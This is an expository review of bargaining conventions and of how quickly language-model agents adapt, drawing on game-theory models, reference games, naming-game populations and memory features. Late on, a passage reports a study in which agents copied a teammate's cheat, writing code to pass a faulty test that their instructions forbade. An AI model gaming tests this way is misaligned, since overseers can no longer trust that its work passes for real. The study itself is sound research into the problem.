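Suppose buyers look at 40 past deals and sellers at 20, the convention is 5–5, and demands change in steps of 0.5. A few sellers mistakenly demand 5.5. A buyer who keeps demanding 5 loses any deal with such a seller, while one who drops to 4.5 is safe but gives up a tenth of its earnings. Dropping is worthwhile if sellers demanded 5.5 in more than a tenth of the buyer's sample, or 4 deals out of 40. By the same reasoning, a seller drops to 4.5 after 2 mistaken demands out of 20. Two mistakes are more likely to occur close together than four, so the market tends to move in the buyers' favour.

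The movement stops because a side with more to lose from a failed deal is quicker to concede a small step. When buyers get 6.67 and sellers 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as their samples, a step of 0.5 is 7.5% of the buyers' share and 15% of the sellers'. Each side then gives way after 3 mistakes, and this convention is the hardest to dislodge.

This exact proportion holds when each extra unit of money is worth the same to both sides. The general result is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a reasonable compromise. It gives the division that maximises the product of the two sides' utilities, each raised to a power that reflects how much information that side uses.

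O'Connor reads this as a Red King effect, since the side with the longer memory reacts more slowly and ends up with more. That seems right, but the long-run result for selection strength in the 4–6 game is the reverse, with the more responsive side doing better. The two results are easier to reconcile in terms of steadiness. A side with long records rarely gives way in response to the other side's mistakes, and a side under strong selection rarely copies its own members' mistaken concessions. Mistakes are therefore unlikely to push either side out of a favourable convention, although the first counts as slow and the second as fast.

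Agastya adds that the side that gets more of any unclaimed surplus does worse in the long run. If buyers get half of whatever neither side has demanded, they lose only half as much by lowering their demand, so it takes half as many mistakes to make them lower it. They end up with only a third of the total against sellers who have equally long records but get none of the unclaimed surplus.

O'Connor explains that when members of the same side have memories of different lengths, the shortest one determines the result. If one buyer looks at only 10 deals while the others look at 40, in the long run all the buyers bargain as if they looked at 10. Against sellers who look at 20, the buyers' share falls from 6.67 to 3.33. This happens because a single buyer who overreacts to one or two odd demands can start a change that spreads to everyone else.

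Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*, found the same pattern when people learn about past deals from their contacts. The least connected members weaken the whole group, so a group does better when it has many connections and they are evenly spread. Gallo suggests this explains prices at New York's Fulton fish market, where Asian buyers paid white sellers less than white buyers did for the same fish. The gap appeared only after a few hours of trading, and prices became more uniform among the Asian buyers but not among the white ones. Both patterns would be expected if Asian buyers shared information more closely, although the sales data don't show who was talking to whom. According to O'Connor, a later version included an experiment in which groups with fewer connections did worse on average.

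Young's result also takes time to appear. If 1% of demands are mistakes, about one in a thousand samples of 20 deals contains 3 or more mistakes. If both sides had records ten times as long, the same proportion would require 30 mistakes in a sample of 200, which would practically never happen. Two sides with long records could therefore stay indefinitely in whichever convention they reached first.

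Memory still matters while that first convention is forming, but here a longer memory isn't always an advantage. A side with long records keeps acting on old evidence, as the majority does in O'Connor's simulations, and whether this helps depends on which demands are possible.

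## Adaptation within a single conversation

An AI agent can change its behaviour within seconds during a conversation, because the model recalculates its probabilities from the whole context at every reply. Suppose the agent demands 6 nine times out of ten when its context contains only the company's instructions. Once the context also includes two messages in which the seller turns down 6, the agent might demand 6 only three times out of ten, even though its weights haven't changed.

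If a program then deletes the messages, the probability of demanding 6 returns to exactly nine in ten, because the refusals existed only as text. Nobody could return a sales manager to last month's state of mind this way.

During a conversation, the model has a more reliable record of it than a person does. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that models of this type can draw on any earlier part of the text, which potentially lets them recall earlier wording without error. This makes fast adaptation possible, but a model can have the whole history available and still make little use of it. Most of the evidence on this comes from a game about naming pictures.

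### Naming pictures together

In a repeated reference game, two partners see the same set of pictures. One describes a picture and the other tries to pick it out, usually with feedback on whether the choice was right. The same pictures come up repeatedly. They are often tangrams, figures that are made of simple geometric shapes and have no obvious names.

People usually start with long descriptions and end with short labels. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becoming "the dinosaur". Many other labels would have worked equally well, so the one two people settle on is a small convention between them. Some researchers call it a conceptual pact and reserve "convention" for wording a whole community shares.

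The game can show whether a model changes its behaviour in response to a partner and how many rounds this takes, but not who would get the larger share in a negotiation, because both partners want the same thing.

The first results were poor. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models on a game where four similar pictures each came up six times. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the two weaker models mostly repeated themselves. The three stronger models behaved like human speakers only when explicitly told to shorten their messages and reuse the same words. GPT-4 did much better as a listener, and its accuracy in following a partner's shorthand improved almost as people's does.

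### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues paired students with each other or with GPT-5, and GPT-5 with copies of itself. They recruited 168 students and kept data from the 109 who finished. Each pair played five blocks of ten rounds, with each of ten tangrams appearing once per block. The partners took turns describing the tangrams, and both saw the result after each round. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus some on how to format its answers. The students weren't told what kind of partner they had, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

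The table shows how each kind of pair changed between the first block and the last. Overlap is the share of words that a description had in common with the pair's previous description of the same figure.

| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Human–AI | 54% to about 70% | Longer than human pairs' throughout, about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |
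| AI–AI | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the human figure |

The AI pairs improved fastest. They reached 86% in the second block, after describing each figure only once, and 99% by the fourth. But their descriptions barely got shorter. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because producing words takes people time and effort but takes a model none.

The mixed pairs also improved, but they ended up less accurate than human pairs had been at the start. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions of the figures were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% in AI pairs, which relied on lists of shapes. People in mixed pairs often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Humans and AI systems could each form conventions with their own kind, so Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start.

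### Changing without learning from success

Someone who learns from results keeps a name that worked and changes one that failed. Jones and colleagues tested for this by comparing descriptions that followed a success with descriptions that followed a failure. People reused more of the previous wording after a success, whichever kind of partner they had. GPT-5 did the same with another copy of itself, but when it described figures to people, success made no detectable difference (p = 0.307, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time).

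This analysis was exploratory, and not detecting a difference doesn't prove that there is none. But a shortage of mistakes can't explain the result, because the mixed pairs got between 30% and 46% of their rounds wrong. The AI pairs made hardly any mistakes in the later blocks and still showed the effect.

In the bargaining models, adaptation speed covers only changes that depend on payoffs. The wording in mixed pairs changed over the 50 rounds, but by this measure GPT-5's adaptation speed towards people was close to zero. Similarly, a buying agent could pick up a seller's phrasing and tone within minutes without adjusting its demands based on which earlier ones the seller had accepted.

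In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt that added instructions to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They had adjusted this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions shrank the way people's do. They then compared 39 sessions using this prompt with 39 using the original prompt and 32 between people.

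The new prompt made GPT-5 look much more human. Messages in the mixed pairs were about as short as those between people, and 59% of GPT-5's partners thought it was a person, up from 12% with the original prompt. Accuracy rose only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained well below that of human pairs, and overlap was still lower too.

GPT-5 now reused wording significantly more often if it had worked (p < 0.001). This is surprising because the extra instructions were about style and length. The reason may be that a speaker must either keep or replace a two-word name, whereas a 50-word list of shapes can vary a little each time regardless of earlier results. A few lines of instructions changed how the model responded to payoffs while its weights stayed the same.

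The shorter messages are weaker evidence of adaptation, because a model told to shorten its descriptions would presumably do so even if its partner had stopped understanding them.

### AI pairs that got worse

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found that even two copies of the same model could fail. In their version, one partner described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to pick them out of 16 and arrange them to match, with both free to write to each other. Each pair did this four times, with the same baskets and the same partner describing them. The study included 32 human pairs, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 copies and 39 mixed pairs.

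Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90%. The AI pairs began at 92% and fell to 77% by the fourth round, while using about as many words as at the start. The worst decline came when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, with accuracy starting at 85% and dropping by about 15 percentage points per round. Some of the people asked for clarification at first and then seemed to give up.

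Some of the decline had little to do with names. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or switched to the wrong basket partway through. It also added new details to descriptions that had already worked.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why AI pairs succeeded in one and failed in the other. Jones and colleagues had partners swap roles, and they set GPT-5 to write out a small amount of reasoning before each answer. Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning off so that GPT-5.2 would reply at a conversational pace. When they turned it on in follow-up games, AI pairs finished the fourth round at 92% or 100%. This is only a hint that reasoning helps, because they ran each of these versions at most twice and a single basket is worth 8 percentage points.

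Pairing different models usually made results worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%, whichever gave the descriptions. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to Claude Opus 4.5, the pair finished at 8%. These results fit Jones and colleagues' suggestion that partners need a similar way of seeing things, and they could matter in markets where a buyer and a seller use AI agents from different developers.

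Similar models may also appear to have agreed on names when they would have used the same words anyway. Wang and colleagues tested this by combining rounds from separate games, in which players described the same tangram at about the same stage, as if those players had been partners. If partners develop their wording together, real pairs should share more of it than these invented pairs. Among humans, the odds of using shared wording were nearly seven times as high for real pairs as for invented ones. Among copies of GPT-5, about 98% of messages contained shared wording whether or not the two copies had interacted.

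But the AI messages averaged nearly 60 words, so almost any two would have something in common, which made learning hard to detect with this test. Shared training also can't explain why Jones and colleagues' AI pairs improved from 56% right in the first block to 99% in the fourth. The two copies were just as similar in the first block as in the fourth, so they must have learned something from the game in between.

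### Training sets the speed

Developers can train a model to adapt more within a conversation. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did this with simulated games between two models:

1. One model wrote four descriptions of the same picture.
2. A second model guessed the picture from each description.
3. The researchers trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that worked over any that were longer or had failed.

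The trained model then played with people, with its weights frozen. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while its partners' success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The training never compared one round with an earlier one, so it didn't directly teach the model to shorten its messages over time. The model presumably shortened them because a short name works better once the partners have some history.

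The choice of reward made a large difference. A version trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer during the game. Another, trained only for brevity, wrote short messages, but a listener using them could do little better than guess.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two small models on passages from 2,000 television scripts instead of simulated games. In each passage, a character mentions something at length and a later line refers to it more briefly. They trained the models to prefer the brief version for repeated mentions, then tested them on a game in which players describe everyday objects without naming them. After training, Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26% over the game, from 42 to 31 characters, and Meta's Llama by 14%. Neither had become more efficient before the training. People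 got down to 17 characters, although this figure leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording.

How fast a model adapts within a conversation therefore depends on how its developer trained it, even though its weights stay fixed during the conversation. The same may well be true of bargaining. An agent rewarded only for closing deals might give way after a single refusal, while one rewarded only on price might let too many deals fail.

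### Opponents who change their strategy

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the picture games, each of two players can gain at the other's expense. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players faced an opponent that switched strategy partway through the game. People took 5.4 rounds on average to recover, while the best model took 3.7.

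Ten people took part, too few to establish a difference of 1.7 rounds. If one of them had taken ten more rounds, the human average would have risen by one round. The model had also performed best in an earlier part of the study, so its result may not be typical of AI models.

The paper's introduction also contradicts its results by stating that the models adapted more slowly than people. Some of the reported payoffs are impossible. Against an opponent that never changed strategy, people supposedly cooperated 78.5% of the time and earned 4.12 on average, but under the stated rules they could have earned at most about 3.4 per round.

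A much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 with 411 people. Each game consisted of 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a simple program whose moves followed a pattern. Players could win consistently only by noticing the pattern and exploiting it. The strongest models won more often than people and could beat opponents with more complicated patterns. The researchers also searched for short computer programs to predict each player's choices. The programs that best predicted the strongest models kept a more detailed record of the opponent's habits than those that best predicted people.

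These results seem hard to reconcile with the tangram game, where GPT-5's descriptions to people did not depend on whether earlier ones had succeeded. One difference is that in rock-paper-scissors, the score is the whole point of the game and follows directly from each move. In the tangram game, the model also has to work out which part of a long description caused the problem. A price negotiation has elements of both, because a refusal is clear but the reason for it may not be.

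Rock-paper-scissors is also a purely antagonistic game, and in Veller and colleagues' models, faster adaptation is never a disadvantage in such games. A buying agent that noticed a seller's stubbornness just as quickly, by contrast, might give in sooner.

Research on bargaining has focused more on offers and outcomes than on speed. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with several small models in negotiations over a single price. People held firm for long periods, conceded in bursts and settled near $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept. GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no resistance as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini was more rigid as a seller than people were. There may be no typical speed at which AI systems concede, even among similar models.

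Other comparisons suggest that models can be too accommodating. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the models accepted most offers, while people made concessions guided by fairness. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a study by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The suppliers reproduced many patterns of human bargaining, but their behaviour was stable only when they had outside guidance on the lowest profit to accept. Without such a limit, an agent's demands may depend too heavily on what the other side has just written.

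### What carries over to the next encounter

In one part of the experiment in *Playing Against the Machine*, 54 people each played seven prisoner's dilemma games against GPT-5.2, without any chat. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. The experimenters cleared the model's context before every new game, so people met the same model repeatedly but it started afresh each time.

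GPT-5.2 responded quickly within a game. It mostly played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. When a person defected, it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average. It didn't change between games, and it cooperated in the opening round of nearly every one.

The people did change how they played from game to game. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds over the first three games and 52% over the last three. The model began each game in the same state, so the increase must have come from what people had learned. They may have learned about the game in general as well as about GPT-5.2, because cooperation also tends to rise with experience when people play each other.

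The packaging company's agent would be in the same position if every order started a new conversation. Suppose it always demands 6 at first and drops to 4 after the third refusal. A sales manager who notices this will refuse three times on every order and get 6. If the agent never gave way, the same manager would learn to accept 4. Although the agent concedes quickly within an order, it does so in the same way every time, so sellers can learn to exploit it.

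The company could avoid these resets by keeping a single conversation open with each seller for months, or by having a program save notes between conversations. An open conversation would let the agent respond to a seller's behaviour across many orders, but Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lose track of things as a conversation grows. Whatever the agent learned from one seller would still not reach the copies that deal with the others.

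## Conventions in groups of AI agents that learn only from context

Agents with frozen weights can still form a group-wide convention, provided each keeps a short record of its recent encounters in its context. If the agents keep changing partners, a choice that worked in one pair can spread to others.

Researchers have mostly studied how conventions form in these groups with the naming game. Two players each pick a name for the same thing without seeing the other's choice, and they score if the names match. In the classical mathematical model, each player keeps a list of the names it has come across, and when two players match, both delete every other name from their lists. The group eventually settles on one name, even though no player sees the whole group or tries to organise it.

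### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the game in groups of 24 copies. A program picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, each copy gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. Each agent's context contained the rules and, for each of its last five encounters, both letters and the payoff. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a group.

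Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of three Llama models all settled on a single letter. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

In a version of the naming game with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after one match and switched 97.3% of the time after one mismatch. A single payoff almost determined the next choice, so adaptation could hardly be faster. When GPT-5 described tangrams to people, its descriptions did not depend on success in this way, but the naming-game prompt made the task much easier by listing every payoff and telling the agent to examine the history.

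However, the agents' responses favored M. When agents had tried both letters in two mismatches, those that had last played Q switched to M 85% of the time, while those that had last played M switched to Q only 45% of the time. Agents chose M 51% of the time in their first encounter and 56% in their third. M succeeded more often as more agents played it, so groups tended to settle on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it appears in the group's choice of convention even when the agents' first choices show no clear preference.

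They also tested how easily a settled group could change, by adding agents that always played the other letter and so had an adaptation speed of zero. In experiments with people, such a committed minority has taken over once it made up about 25% of the group. In the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, and depended heavily on which letter the other agents' model favoured. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

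### The data-leakage objection

The models' training data may have included descriptions of experiments like this one. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents could simply be reproducing what they learned about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the rules resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the program narrowed each agent's options to the last matching name, which would make later matches unsurprising.

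Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that an agent can't work out which letter to choose just by recognising the game, since all letters have the same payoff. When they asked the models who they were playing against, every answer was a single opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter makes sense against one opponent, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why committed minorities succeed in changing a convention, because the textbook advice in a settled group is to keep the existing one. The narrowing of options treats all names alike, so it can't produce a bias towards one of them.

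The reply is convincing about the choice of name and the tipping points. It leaves open whether the habit of repeating what worked comes from training, and at least some of it probably does. This matters less for measuring adaptation speed than it may seem, because a habit learned in training can still be a response to payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games, but a student who applies a lesson from a lecture is still responding to payoffs. Agreement that involves no response to payoffs is a harder problem.

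### Agreement before any learning

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found agreement of this kind. The tests used twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The setup again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five encounters. A group counted as having a convention once 95% of its last 50 encounters were matches. The classical model, whose players have no favourite names, took a median of 2,076 encounters to agree.

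Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, and six of them did so after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records for five of these six, and in all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty encounters. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. Many of these agents were playing for the first time and had nothing in memory, so they couldn't have learned the name from one another.

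All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program had counted any unreadable answer as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The five groups then needed 75 to 129 encounters. Bin Tareaf puts the slowdown at 1.5 to 2.5 times for seven of the eight models retested, although the paper elsewhere describes one of those seven, R1-Distill, as no slower. Agents using the eighth model agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before.

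The names' positions in the list had therefore hidden some real negotiation. But most of the models still settled on the same name as before, which suggests that their weights biased them towards the name itself as well as its place in the list. Even with shuffled lists, the groups that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the classical model.

A group's convergence speed is how soon its members agree, and it can be high even when their adaptation speed is zero. Suppose every agent picks the name A 99% of the time, whatever happens. About 98% of encounters match from the start, so the group has a convention after 50 encounters, although no agent has learned anything. If another name began to earn twice the reward, these agents would keep choosing A. A group that started evenly divided and responded to every reward would take longer to agree, but it could later change its convention.

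In Bin Tareaf's tests with committed minorities, groups of Gemma 2 agents reached a convention after about 130 encounters, far sooner than in the classical model. Yet they kept it even when committed agents made up 40% of the group, whereas groups of Qwen3-32B agents gave theirs up when committed agents made up 20%.

The packaging company could make the same mistake about its own agent. If several hundred copies all demand 6 on the first morning, they have agreed very quickly, but the sellers have not influenced them yet. Their shared demand comes from the weights and the company's instructions.

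### Large groups with only one possible outcome

In a large enough group, the model's built-in tendencies can completely determine the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this for four models and eleven pairs of words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run with the models themselves.

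A few chance matches can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a larger group they average out. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which groups always settled on the same word ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Testing a single agent doesn't reliably predict which convention a group will adopt. A Llama agent with an empty memory favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual tendencies, yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". The outcome depends on how a model responds to each mixture of successes and failures, which its first choice doesn't show.

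By Anagnou and Salge's test, a pattern that is the same in every run is not a norm, because similar groups must be able to end up with different norms. The losing word might still be stable if a group started with it, which would satisfy a looser definition of convention. Either way, a large group's history no longer decides the outcome. The agents adjust to each other within seconds, but they will reach the same word next month unless someone changes the weights, the prompt or how the agents meet.

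Limiting which agents can meet can also change how long agreement takes. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities but restricted who could meet whom. When each agent had only four possible partners, groups based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as when anyone could meet anyone. The agents were identical, so the network caused the whole difference. The restriction usually didn't change which word won, but it moved most GPT-4o groups from "she" to "he".

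Convergence speed therefore reflects at least three things besides adaptation: the agents' initial preferences, group size and the pattern of contact. To measure adaptation itself, a researcher has to change what an agent earns and see how much its next choices change, as in the two-letter game.

### When different models share a group

A market may contain agents built on several models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small. Each model was assigned a label, a meaningless string of five letters. Each agent could remember 20 labels, and its memory initially contained only its model's label. In each encounter, one agent said a label and the other added it to its memory, dropping the oldest.

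In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's. In groups with 12 agents of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5, 81% for Claude 5, 67% for Gemma 4 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the other label, while the larger model's agents moved much less. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, so no model clearly dominated.

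Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how each model uses its memory. If a label fills 12 of the 20 places in memory, an agent that chose labels in proportion to how often they appear there would choose it 60% of the time. The models choose the most common label more often than that, and the gap is larger for larger models. An agent running on a larger model therefore keeps repeating its original label while a few other labels enter its memory. But once another label becomes the most common one there, the same tendency pushes the agent towards that label.

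The side that moved less got its way, as in a Red King effect, but the experiment doesn't measure adaptation speed as the bargaining models define it, because the agents had no payoffs to respond to. The prompt mentioned no reward and no goal of agreeing, and the agents responded to how often they heard a label. The larger model's agents also gained nothing from winning.

Doubling the memory length multiplied the number of encounters needed by roughly 1.5 to 1.9, because each new label replaced a smaller part of what the agent remembered. A developer who gives an agent a longer record may therefore make it slower to adapt, even though the model and its weights are the same.

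### One example can be enough

Agents can also change their behavior after seeing what someone else did, without trying it themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed that test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models with fixed weights.

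In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted each submission. Seeing a single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

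Some of this copying was a response to success. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Individuals in the model by Veller and colleagues also copy successful peers more often. But 68% is still high for a cheat that was penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. The example gave them a working method whether or not it had succeeded, so only part of the change counts as adaptation to payoffs.

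The change was also short-lived. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours and rose from 11% to 30% of agents within three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

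Vaid's results show how much a model's behavior can change after one example while its weights stay the same. The agents were solving programming problems, though, and a bargaining agent may behave differently. If the packaging company's agents shared a record of deals, one accepted price of 96 might influence the next offer to every seller.

### From names to shares

In the naming game, both players earn 100 points whether they agree on Q or M, so neither has a reason to prefer one name over the other. The game can measure how quickly agents respond to payoffs, but it can't show a Red King effect because neither side can win a larger share.

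*Battle of the Sexes*, a standard game in economics, adds the missing conflict because two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. In the version used by *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), if the agents agree, one receives 10 and the other 7, and if they disagree, both receive nothing. If agents keep settling on one side's favourite, this may indicate dominance or bias. But the game involves two individual agents, not populations that adapt at different speeds.

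Language models have also played Divide the Dollar, a Nash demand game for more than two players. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), the agents' first demands for shares of 100 were close to an equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its demand alone. After they had been paid, they began to demand more than the equilibrium allowed. Success seems to have led these agents to raise their demands, whereas in the naming game it led agents to repeat their choice. A response rule measured in one game may therefore be a poor predictor of behavior in another. These agents all belonged to a single group, so no convention could form between a fast-adapting side and a slow one.

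*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) divides its agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another, and a log records who gave what to whom. The group names and log resemble the remembered tags in Axtell, Epstein and Young's simulation, but here the recipients can't refuse or make demands of their own. Letting agents keep points for themselves in one version made more difference than anything else the experimenters varied. This is another reason to be cautious about applying results from games in which agents have nothing to lose.

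Bin Tareaf's tests included an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In a modified version, the responder got 40 points for refusing, so it should have refused any smaller offer. Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, set its minimum at 40. Qwen3-8B, whose agents had agreed on a name in every run of the naming game, accepted even an offer of 10. The models were small and the decisions were one-off, but the result shows that agents can agree quickly on names and still disregard payoffs when bargaining.

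No published experiment yet seems to have had two groups of language-model agents with different adaptation speeds play a repeated Nash demand game. In such an experiment, one group could remember 5 deals and the other 20, with both using the same model and prompt. Experimenters would first need to check what the agents demand with an empty memory, since a built-in preference for an even split could determine the outcome before speed had any effect. They could then compare demands of 4 and 6 with demands of 2 and 8. If the agents behave like the populations in the replicator equations, the advantage should shift from the slower group to the faster one between the first pair of demands and the second.

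## Stored memory and training on live use

Stored memory and online learning both let an agent carry what it learns in one conversation into later ones without a new release. With either, the packaging company's agent could use in April what it learned from March's orders.

### What an agent keeps, and who shares it

Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs a service on which each agent session starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that customers can connect a session to a memory store, a collection of text files. The service adds a short description of the store to the agent's instructions, and the agent can read, edit and add files as it works. Suggested contents include user preferences, project conventions and earlier mistakes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a related feature that lets the agent look up files when it needs them instead of loading everything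 at the start. A note therefore affects later work only if the agent wrote it and later opens the file containing it.

ChatGPT's memory works more in the background. The first version, from 2024, mostly saved details when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that these notes went out of date, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Since 2025, a separate process has reviewed past chats and updated the memory, and OpenAI introduced a more capable version in June 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that between the 2025 and 2026 versions, OpenAI's scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy. ChatGPT doesn't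 consult its memory every time, but looks for earlier context when this is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

These scores measure how well ChatGPT remembers and follows what users have told it, which is different from adaptation speed. A buying agent could remember that a seller prefers to talk on Tuesdays and still demand 6 every time.

It also matters who shares the notes. Anthropic's customers can create one store for each user, team or project, or connect many sessions to the same store, in which case changes made in one session reach the others. They can also make a store read-only, so that agents can consult it but not change it. The packaging company could choose any of these arrangements:

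| Who shares the notes | What one seller's refusal can change |
|---|---|
| Only the sessions with that seller | The agent's next demand to that seller |
| Every session, and agents can add notes | The agent's next demand to every seller |
| Every session, but the notes are read-only | Nothing, until a person edits the notes |

None of these would affect another company's agent, even one running on the same weights. ChatGPT's memory is also limited to one person's account, and some users can restrict it to a single project.

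### How much agents gain from experience

An agent that has notes won't necessarily use them well. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sequences of related problems in six areas. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and prices that are sometimes in dollars and sometimes in cents. It can run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it runs fewer, so an agent that remembers the database's quirks should improve. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

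A capable model could score well without learning from experience, so Asawa and colleagues compared each system with a version that started afresh on every problem. Their measure, gain, is the improvement from experience as a share of the maximum possible improvement. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4%. It had no special memory software and kept the full history in its context. The table compares ways of keeping experience for two of the models.

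| Way of keeping experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A notepad that the model rewrites | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant notes | Not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | Not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, so the design of a memory system seems to matter more than whether an agent has one.

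The gains also varied across the six areas. In sales forecasting, the best system had improved by the third problem. In poker, where it could have learned its opponents' strategies, experience made little difference to its performance. Poker is the closest of the six to bargaining, because success depends on how someone else behaves.

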